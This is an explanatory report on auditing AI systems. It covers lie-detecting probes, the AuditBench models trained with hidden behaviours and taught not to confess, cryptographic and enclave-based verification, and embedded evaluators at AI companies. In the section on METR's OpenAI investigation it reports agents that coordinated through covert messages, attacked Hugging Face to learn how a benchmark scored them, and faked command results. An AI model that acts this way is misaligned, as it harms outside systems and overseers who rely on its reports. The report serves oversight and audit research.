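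The result at the lowest level of access is almost inevitable, since the probe evaluated each reply separately and had no earlier data from the model. An auditor who collects many answers from one model could look for contradictions between them. The developer in the experiment also cheated in a fairly simple way, by passing on real activations from the wrong input instead of inventing activations to fit the right one. Goyal and colleagues expect inventing activations to be harder than flipping an answer, but they did not test this.

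The last task, on lies, used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training examples, a user asked whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise got right. The probe's input included the question and the reply, but not the hidden instructions.

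The first hidden layer that the probe could see, the one closest to the output, raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. The size of the benefit depended on how many labelled conversations the auditor had:

| Access | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Data can replace some of the missing access, but on average not all of it. An auditor with access to one layer and 100 conversations did slightly better than one with 3,000 conversations and no access to layers. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

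These averages combine very different results for different language models. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.91 for Gemma and 0.78 for Mistral using only the text of the replies. Full access raised these scores by 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. For Mistral, deeper layers kept improving the score, and more data could make up for missing layers. A single rule for how much access auditors should get may therefore not suit every model.

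The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In some of the new lies, the model responded to a user's harmful intentions by denying that it knew the answer or by choosing a different answer from its usual one. When it chose a different answer, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. Collecting more examples like the original ones made performance on new lies slightly worse on average, and more access made it worse for some lies.

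This is probably because the probes had partly learned to recognise an instruction to lie, which left traces in the activations, rather than lying itself. An auditor who reported the first test's AUROC of 0.99 would overstate how well the method detects a lie that nobody asked for. The fairness and manipulation tasks used classifiers with only five inputs, so their numbers may not carry over to a lender's data with 300 columns. They are better evidence for the general pattern that internals matter less when the audit question is about outputs.

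### Searching for behaviour that nobody has described

In all three tasks, the auditor knew what to look for and had labelled examples of it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) study the harder case in which an auditor must find an unknown problem. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. These behaviours include flattering every user, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

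The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, by training models on conversations that demonstrate it or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess. An automated interrogator extracted confessions, a second language model rewrote the replies to remove them, and the researchers trained the target model on the rewritten versions. A harsher variant also penalised the original confessions. Combining the two teaching methods with the two ways of suppressing confessions, for each of 14 behaviours, produced the 56 models.

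The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target and, in most tests, use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate |
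|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Sampling the user's turn, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

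The three most successful tools all take the model out of its usual role as an assistant. In text completion, the tool gives the model the beginning of an ordinary document to continue. In user-turn sampling, the model writes what a user would say next. In prefilling, the tool writes the first words of the model's reply and the model completes it. A model trained to keep a secret as an assistant may still reveal it in these formats.

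For example, the agent rarely discovered the favouritism towards Anthropic employees by chatting with the target, and none of the white-box tools helped. When the target had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up on this and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

These tools count as black-box because they don't use activations, but an auditor can't run them through an ordinary chat window. They require enough control over the input to remove the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. A contract for "black-box access" may or may not include that control.

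White-box tools did less well. The easiest targets were models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessions. On these, white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same milder training, and they lowered the success rate by three to four points on all models with the harsher training. Much of the best prompting tool's success also came from the models trained on documents, where it reached 83% to 87%. On the hardest targets, no tool beat plain chat by more than about two points.

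Tools often produced useful evidence that the agent didn't use. When the agent had text completion but had to write its own prompts, it didn't use the tool at all in two thirds of its runs. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the given tests. A sparse autoencoder revealed features about the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code. With another target, the same kind of tool showed features about AI governance and criticism of government, which helped the agent find a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. Two prompting tools got 15 out of 16 on that target.

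Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap", and it limits what the comparison can show about human auditors. The percentages measure how well one fairly small model used each tool under a fixed limit. A specialist who saw features about programming contests might have guessed the rest. The researchers expect the gap to narrow as agents become more capable. The tests also did not include natural language autoencoders.

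The evidence from human auditors is limited, but it favours more access. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier game in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues report that the team that could only query the model failed, while a team with the weights and training data succeeded. Only one team failed, so this could be bad luck, and the result doesn't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data. In another game, black-box access was not enough for people to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

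Access alone probably doesn't make audits by people better either. Someone has to think of the right hypothesis, and a distracting tool can make that harder. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and spent half of those runs testing ideas from the summaries. A human team with a week to examine a large set of activations could make the same mistake.

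### Finding the cause in the records

Some questions can't be answered from a model's outputs or activations. The best-known example involves a health algorithm that Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. US health systems used it to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people a year.

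The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and had records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. If equally sick patients had received equal scores, the Black share of patients considered automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

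Race was not among the model's inputs, and an auditor who checked the scores' accuracy would have found little wrong. The model predicted patients' costs for the following year about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients' costs were $5,147 and White patients' were $4,995. The model would have passed a test of calibration, the property that the makers of COMPAS cited in their defence.

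The bias came from using cost as a measure of need. Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but one has more trouble getting to a doctor and so costs the insurer $6,000 a year instead of $8,000. A model that predicts costs perfectly will rank the patient with lower costs as less needy. In the hospital's data, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and a model that predicted cost more accurately reproduced this difference more reliably.

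To confirm the explanation, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way but with different targets:

| What the model predicts | Black share of the highest-risk group |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

The researchers could do this because they knew what the developer had trained the model to predict, and had the inputs, the scores and the patients' later health. Without such information, they write, outsiders "can only guess" at the mechanism behind a disparity. The researchers did not need to trace how the model combined its inputs. An auditor with every weight but no health records could have confirmed that the model worked as its developer intended and still missed the disparity.

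The researchers got their data from a hospital that used the algorithm, and did not contact its manufacturer until they had finished the analysis. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the model to predict a combination of health and cost, and left the rest of its design alone, the excess fell by 84%. An auditor can thus sometimes find a fault from a customer's records without the developer's cooperation, though in this case the manufacturer had to help fix it.

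### Judging a model by its purpose and tests

The health algorithm fits an argument in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018). Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist, objects to the idea that some systems are impossible to understand, because someone built each system for a purpose and decided it was good enough to use. An auditor doesn't have to follow every computation to ask what the purpose was, which requirements followed from it, which trade-offs the developers made and which tests convinced them.

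Kroll compares this with aircraft. Engineers start with properties that must always hold, for example that moving a control moves the corresponding surface on the wing or tail. To ensure this, they may require several motors, so that the others still work if one fails. An inspector can check the property, the requirement and the tests. Kroll thinks that if a software company can't produce documents covering these for a system that significantly affects people, that alone is reason for outsiders to distrust the system.

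He also gives the example of a credit model, which could learn that well-dressed applicants repay their loans more often, since clothes are a sign of income. But good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and applicants could easily dress up to get a loan. A careful review should reject the model for using clothing, even if no one can calculate how much clothing contributed to a particular score.

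Obermeyer and colleagues' findings support Kroll up to a point, because the fault was in a design choice that could be stated in one sentence. But reviewers reading the documents might well have approved that choice, because predicting cost was standard across the industry and the Society of Actuaries had used it to compare the ten most widely used algorithms. Researchers saw the problem only when they compared the scores with measures of health.

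Another case counts against Kroll's claim that people can always examine and explain how a system works. The researchers who trained networks to recognise race in X-rays had full access and still could not find out how the networks did it. Kroll might reply that a hospital can reject a model whose developers haven't shown that it is safe, even if nobody can explain it. That rule is reasonable for a product with a narrow purpose, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot with thousands of uses. The chatbot's developer can't list everything it must always do, and test results are less convincing if the model can recognise that it is being tested.

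### Which access answers which question

Each row of the table gives the least access an auditor would need to make real progress, assuming the auditor examines the same model the company uses.

| Audit question | Access needed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the model approve members of each group? | Queries on realistic inputs, and the applicants' group membership | Does not show why the rates differ |
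| How often is the model right, and for whom? | Past scores and later outcomes | Depends on measuring the right outcome |
| Does changing one input change the decision? | Queries, and a dictionary that defines the inputs | Can miss influence through proxies |
| Did the developer return the model's real answer to a query? | Raw scores and hidden layers | Untested against forged activations |
| Is a reply a known kind of lie? | One hidden layer near the output, and labelled examples | Works poorly on new kinds of lie |
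| Does the model have a problem that nobody has described? | Full control over the input format; activations and training data can give further leads | A search that finds nothing proves little |
| Which inputs cause the worst failures? | Gradients, or a similar open model to attack instead | Attacks may not carry over from the open model |
| Can someone bring back an ability that the developer tried to remove? | Fine-tuning, ideally with the developer's code and settings | A failed attempt may only mean poor settings |
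| Does the model predict the thing it is supposed to measure? | The training target, the input data, and independent outcomes | Outcome records may not exist or may be biased |
| Did the developers take reasonable care? | Requirements, design documents and internal test results | Documents can justify a common but mistaken choice |

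## How can auditors get access without exposing secrets, and know they saw the real model?

Giving auditors more access puts trade secrets and personal data at risk, and a thief could misuse a copy of a very capable model. A developer can reduce these risks by keeping the model on its own computers, but then the auditor has to trust that the answers come from the right model. Pogorelec (2026) writes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that an outside evaluator cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one being served.

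### Interfaces, secure rooms and legal duties

One way to protect the weights is for the auditor to send a program to the developer's servers, which run it on the real model and return only the result. OpenAI offered a limited version of this when it let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 without receiving the weights. For more complicated tests, Casper and colleagues describe a scheme in which auditors get full copies of a mock model and mock data, develop their tests on them, and then submit the tests to run on the real model and data.

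An auditor can sometimes work out weights that the developer withholds. If an interface reports that missed payments added 1.4 to the score of someone who missed two, the auditor can calculate that the weight is 0.7. But a few weights from a large network would be of little use to a thief. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for settling disputes when a developer objects to a specific request. They consider it an open research problem to design an interface that is secure and still flexible enough for a rigorous audit.

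Auditors can also work in a secure room at the developer's offices, where they can use the model freely without taking a copy away. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to inspect nuclear facilities in person.

Financial auditors also see confidential records. Their contracts forbid disclosure, and rules require them to be independent of the client. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission can punish auditors who use what they learn for personal gain. AI auditors with similar duties might be no more likely to leak secrets than the developer's own researchers, whom competitors regularly try to hire. But Casper and colleagues are unsure that, without such laws, companies could hold visiting auditors to their rules as firmly as they hold employees.

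Social media companies have given outsiders controlled access, with discouraging results. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* lists several cases. Facebook changed its algorithm without notice during a 2020 study of polarisation, and errors in data it supplied undermined published research. Data from TikTok's research interface did not match what users saw.

The paper also describes a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. Reuters found that Meta had monitored which keywords Japanese regulators used to look for scams, then repeatedly run the same searches and deleted the advertisements they turned up. The regulators saw fewer scams, but Meta had not introduced systematic checks of its advertisers. These cases involved data, not model weights, but any company that runs the interface for its own audit can see what the auditor is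 looking for and control the results.

### Proving an answer without revealing the model

Cryptography can remove some of this need for trust. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. An audit of the hypothetical lender could work like this:

1. The lender publishes a *commitment* to its weights. This is a short code computed from the weights and some random data. The code doesn't reveal the weights, and the lender can't later find different weights that match it.
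2. The auditor chooses 3,500 men and 3,500 women from the lender's applicants, enough to measure the approval gap to within five percentage points.
3. The lender runs the committed model on all 7,000 and returns each decision with a proof that the committed weights produced it.
4. The auditor checks the proofs against the commitment and counts the approvals.

Suppose the lender approved 72% of men (2,520) and 60% of women (2,100), a gap of 12 percentage points. To report a gap of three points instead, the lender would have to claim 315 more approvals for women and would need a proof of a false statement for each one.

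A proof can be far quicker to check than the computation itself. Suppose the lender claims to have computed the sum z for 1,000 applicants with its simple model of five weights and a constant. After the lender has fixed its claims, the checker picks a random multiplier r for each applicant and tests whether

Σ rᵢzᵢ = w · (Σ rᵢxᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the claimed sum for applicant i, xᵢ is that applicant's data, and w lists the model's weights. The right-hand side combines 1,000 applications into one and runs the model once. If any claimed sum is wrong, the two sides have about a one in two billion chance of matching when all arithmetic is modulo a prime near two billion.

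Real systems use similar checks for the layers of a neural network and compare non-linear steps with a table of permitted inputs and outputs. Their chance of error is much smaller, and a zero-knowledge system also masks the numbers so that the checker never sees w.

Even with the proof, the answers themselves can reveal information about the model. If the lender returned z for six suitably different applicants, the auditor could solve six equations and recover the entire simple model. Yes-or-no decisions reveal less, and the lender could reveal even less by proving only the two totals. *FairZK* (2025) measures fairness from the model's weights and summary information about the inputs, so it doesn't need individual decisions. It proved the result for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds.

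### How large a model can developers prove?

Cryptographic proofs are now feasible for large language models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a model and then prove that a response came from it, and tested it on a model with 400 billion parameters. In February of that year, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) still described such proofs as infeasible for large models.

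| Source | Model | Text covered | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) | GPT-2 Large | 16 tokens | 526 seconds on 32 processor threads |
| *zkLLMPoT* (2026) | Model with 13 billion parameters | 512 tokens | 131 seconds, plus a one-off commitment |
| Solberg (2026), in *Sable* | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds on one GPU |
| Pogorelec, on FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds on one GPU, when proving many requests together |

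The systems in the table differ in hardware and in exactly what they prove, so the rows aren't a ranking. FlashProve is fast partly because its test model uses only about 17 billion of its parameters per token. For comparison, *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites an earlier system that needed 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion parameters.

At FlashProve's speed, proving the 7,000 decisions in the fairness audit would take about 18 hours on one GPU if each application filled 1,024 tokens. Checking the proofs would take about 41 hours on a single processor thread, and less with several. The commitment takes 39 minutes and then covers roughly 16 million requests. This is practical for an audit, but proving every customer's requests would take about 72 times as much GPU time as serving the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

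Some of these proofs can reveal the weights. Sable is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. The fairness audit alone could require a third of that number, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) offers a much faster method. The developer commits to a record of the whole computation, then opens a small part of it for checking. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas a full zero-knowledge proof for a 7-billion-parameter model took 388 seconds. But each check reveals the weights in the opened part.

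The model in the proof can also differ from the one customers use. Companies usually run language models with floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary with the hardware and the order of the calculations. Sable and FlashProve replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose a different next token from the original at 13.7% of positions, and FlashProve's version of Llama did so at 7% to 9%. An auditor would therefore have proof about a model similar to the deployed one, unless the company served the whole-number version to everyone.

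By default, a FlashProve proof also covers only one token, the model's top choice after the given text. That is enough for a lender's "yes" or "no", but not for a chatbot's advice. An optional setting covers every token of a reply, but its test is looser than checking that each token was the model's top choice. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling or detect when someone has cut a reply short.

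Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, proposes to prove the served model itself by checking random samples of its computation and allowing for normal rounding. If a share σ of the work is wrong, the chance that k samples all miss it is

(1 − σ)^k

With σ = 0.5, 105 samples reduce the chance of cheating undetected to 2^−105. The chance must be this small because a dishonest company could prepare a huge number of proofs in private and submit one that passes by luck. However, a company could still skip just under half of the work every time and pass. Lowering σ to 0.1 would take 6.6 times as many samples. In a test on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, generating the proof took about 103 times as long as generating the answer, so Song suggests proving only about 1% of responses.

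### Audits inside attested hardware

An *enclave* is a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its own memory, so that not even the computer's owner can read what is inside. Its chip holds a secret key and uses it to sign a fingerprint of the software that the enclave has loaded. This signed statement is called an attestation. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to run an audit between two parties who don't trust each other:

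1. The enclave starts from publicly available software and creates an encryption key. The chip attests that the key belongs to an enclave running that software.
2. The developer uses this key to send its model in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with the test program and questions.
3. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and produces a single overall result.
4. The chip signs fingerprints of the model and the test together with the result, and the enclave publishes this record in a public log.

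The auditor never sees the weights. The developer can't train the model to pass the test because it never sees the questions. Releasing only one overall result limits how much information a malicious test program could leak. The same design could probably run tests that read the model's activations, because the test program runs alongside the weights. Schnabl and colleagues tried only ordinary benchmarks.

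In one test, Llama 3.1 8B ran on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks inside Amazon's Nitro enclaves. The enclaves had no GPU, so the model produced only 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU outside an enclave. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar processor without one, and $0.12 on the GPU. Running without a GPU multiplied the cost by about 22, and using the enclave roughly doubled that.

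The model also had to be compressed to fit into the enclave's memory. The compressed version scored 51.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the uncompressed version scored 58.9% on the GPU. An attestation can confirm that the compressed version was made from the original, but its test results are only an estimate of how the original would perform.

Newer GPUs support enclaves and lose far less speed. Song cites measurements on Nvidia's H100 in which the enclave reduced output by 2.9% under heavy use and by 15.4% with one request at a time, far less than FlashProve's 72-fold overhead. However, Schnabl and colleagues reported in 2025 that such enclaves could not yet span several GPUs, which the largest models need. Song also says the approach doesn't extend to other chips that some companies use, such as Google's TPUs.

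In exchange for this speed, everyone has to trust that the hardware manufacturer's secret keys are safe, that its firmware does what it should, and that nobody can read or alter the enclave's memory from outside. Researchers have repeatedly found attacks on enclaves. Auditors could repeat an audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. But this puts the secrets at greater risk, because a flaw in any one of the enclaves could expose the weights.

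OpenMined, which develops privacy technology, used enclaves for an AI evaluation in 2023. Schnabl and colleagues say its system lacked generality and reproducibility.

### Hiding the auditor's questions

If the developer knows which answers the auditor will count, it can pass a fairness test by changing very few of them. In an audit of 400 people, half from each group, changing two answers is enough to hide one percentage point of the gap. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits* tries to prevent this by hiding the auditor's choice of questions:

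1. The developer and the auditor agree on a large set of candidates, such as 2,778 defendants from the COMPAS data.
2. The developer runs its model on all of them and commits to the table of answers.
3. The auditor secretly picks a random sample, here 1,389 people, and retrieves only their answers.

The last step uses private information retrieval. Suppose the table holds the answers 1, 0, 1, 1 and the auditor wants the third. The auditor encrypts the list 0, 0, 1, 0 and sends it to the developer. With suitable encryption, the developer can multiply each entry by the matching answer and add up the results without decrypting anything. The total is an encrypted 1, which only the auditor can read. The auditor learns only the third answer, and the developer can't tell which answer was retrieved.

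Retrieval takes very little time. One retrieval took around a millisecond from a 128-kibibyte table, which could hold about a million yes-or-no answers, and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gibibyte table. These times exclude preparing the table. The developer also has to run its model on every candidate, which could take more computation than the retrieval if the model is a language model.

The auditor has a second defence, which is to include some people for whom the model's real answer is already known, perhaps because the auditor applied through the public website. If the developer has changed one of these answers, the auditor can catch it. With 50 such checks, each with an 80% chance of going unrecognised, the researchers calculated these results for a developer that wants to hide half of its gap:

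| Data and groups | Answers changed, ordinary audit | Answers changed, hidden sample | Chance of detection, ordinary audit | Chance of detection, hidden sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit default, gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hate speech is so much harder because one group makes up only 8% of the candidates, and changing a few answers in a small group shifts its average a lot.

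The advantage in the table depends on how cautious the developer is. The formula behind it gives a number of changes that would be enough to pass with a chosen probability, in this case 80%:

(true gap − permitted gap + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n)) × N

Here δ is the accepted chance of failing, and n and N are the sizes of the smaller group in the sample and in the candidate set. The square root is a safety margin, because a random sample may show a larger gap than the whole set. In all three rows the margin is larger than the permitted gap, so the researchers assumed that the developer would remove the gap entirely. A developer that accepted roughly an even chance of failing could change half as many answers. For COMPAS, that would be about 78 of 2,778, the same share as 39 of 1,389. The auditor would be no more likely to catch it than in an ordinary audit.

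So "manipulation-proof" is too strong a term for the protocol, which the researchers call a proof of concept. It stops a developer from correcting only the answers that count toward the audit, but the developer can still change answers throughout the candidate set. A good result is also weak evidence of how the model treats people unlike those in the set.

### Does the audited model serve everyone?

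The commitment in a zero-knowledge audit fixes which model the auditor tested, but doesn't show whether anyone else gets answers from it. A lender could commit to a fair model, use it for every application the auditor submits, and score its real customers with another model, and the proofs would all be valid.

Closing this gap also requires checking real decisions. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) suggests publishing a model's proven test results and letting others challenge its provider to prove that later answers came from the same weights. If one answer in 100 came from a different model, 300 random challenges would have a 95% chance of including at least one such answer. The company must not know in advance which answers someone will challenge, or it could use the audited model for only those. Without such proofs, auditors can compare a service's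 answers with reference samples from the real model, but Song reports that these tests fail when a company replaces 20% of answers or fewer.

In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave compares the model's fingerprint with the audited one before answering and attaches an attestation to each reply, so users can check the replies they receive. Loan applicants never use the model themselves, so a regulator would have to pick decisions from the lender's records and demand a proof or an attestation for each.

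Proving that the audited model made each decision would not explain any of the decisions. A rejected applicant could be certain that the audited model refused the loan but still not know whether missed payments or util_6m_adj was responsible. Auditors could still run experiments, such as changing a single input, and the proofs would assure them that the lender did not switch models between the two queries. To find out what a learned feature means, they would still need access to the activations or a developer willing to run the analysis for them.

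FlashProve also requires companies to publish a commitment for each model. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that neither Anthropic nor any other AI company plans to deploy FlashProve.

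## What have outside evaluators been allowed to see, and what does the law require?

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few outsiders work in their offices. These embedded evaluators can read training records, test unreleased models and question staff. No law requires the companies to admit them, so each company negotiates what the evaluators may see and publish.

### Six days at OpenAI

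In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a hidden string. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them left messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Roughly 700 then attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, mainly to find out how the benchmark scored them.

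OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, investigate. The terms appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part in the attack?
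2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal it?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the benchmark itself contribute?

OpenAI asked for the last question to be included. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went and whether the planned fixes were adequate. It also excluded the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier described a much wider investigation that would trace such behaviour to particular training runs and might take weeks or months.

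The investigators could not query the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore couldn't test an explanation by putting the model in a slightly different situation. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, a copy of the message board, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask OpenAI for more data but could not search its systems themselves.

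An outsider in this position depends on the records the company chooses to provide. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out that the set was incomplete, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, including some from the first set. To check the coverage, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity.

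The agents had also faked results in at least 96 transcripts, making it look as if a command had returned something it had not. All the cases the investigators noticed were small tests, though larger fakes might have been harder to spot. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, whose judgment they describe as significantly worse than human researchers'.

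OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's published report, apart from the general scope and terms. METR's private report quoted over 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

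METR also discloses that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right of entry would not have had to weigh that risk.

### Apollo's case for going inside

Outside evaluators have usually tested a model's final version shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, gives three reasons these tests are insufficient. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, when some of the worst risks arise. Many risks also depend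 on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI divides the investigation into four claims, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes from OpenAI's announcement. "Subversion" here means a model secretly working against its developers' intentions.

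| Claim | Where Apollo would look |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training data, saved versions of the model, records of changes to training |
| Strong tests do not provoke subversion | Apollo's own experiments and OpenAI's test results |
| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | Monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | The model's written reasoning and the monitors that read it |

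This design helps because evidence can contradict a specific claim more easily than a general verdict that a model is safe. The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth, because if a model could plan sabotage without leaving readable traces, an investigator who found no attempts would have learned little. The fourth claim may also become harder to support, since the newest models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning.

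### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

METR had already seen unreleased models earlier in the year, when companies shared their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored them for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies then approved what METR could disclose. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff were getting "employee-like access". Six METR employees work at Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto publication, as Boero (2026) also reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

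A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks.

| Arrangement | Scope | Publication and redaction | Payment and resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, with employee-like access for six people | METR publishes, and can disclose that Anthropic required redactions | METR's standard policy is to take no payment; Anthropic provides equipment and workspace |
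| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitoring is planned | METR publishes; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay | METR's standard policy is to take no payment |
| Apollo at OpenAI | The four claims about subversion; six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI provides tools and compute |
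| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks from early December | Transluce publishes, but nothing about internal-only models; OpenAI can request redactions | No payment; OpenAI covers compute, devices and workspace |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of model internals to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings | Goodfire uses its own analysis platform |

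*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Disputes can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

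The restriction on internal-only models matters because the main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal. If Transluce found a problem in a similar model during its pilot, it could tell the committee but not the public.

Critics also object to limits on contact with employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx values these conversations because employees can tell investigators what the investigation is missing.

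Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as essential to the agreement.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and the investigations but concludes that the terms don't meet Altman's promise.

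Companies can also negotiate over timing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. Security researchers commonly accept such a delay because attackers could exploit a flaw that is published before it is fixed. The delay is harder to justify when the finding is that a company broke its own safety policy, since attackers can't exploit that information.

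### Access, independence and evidence

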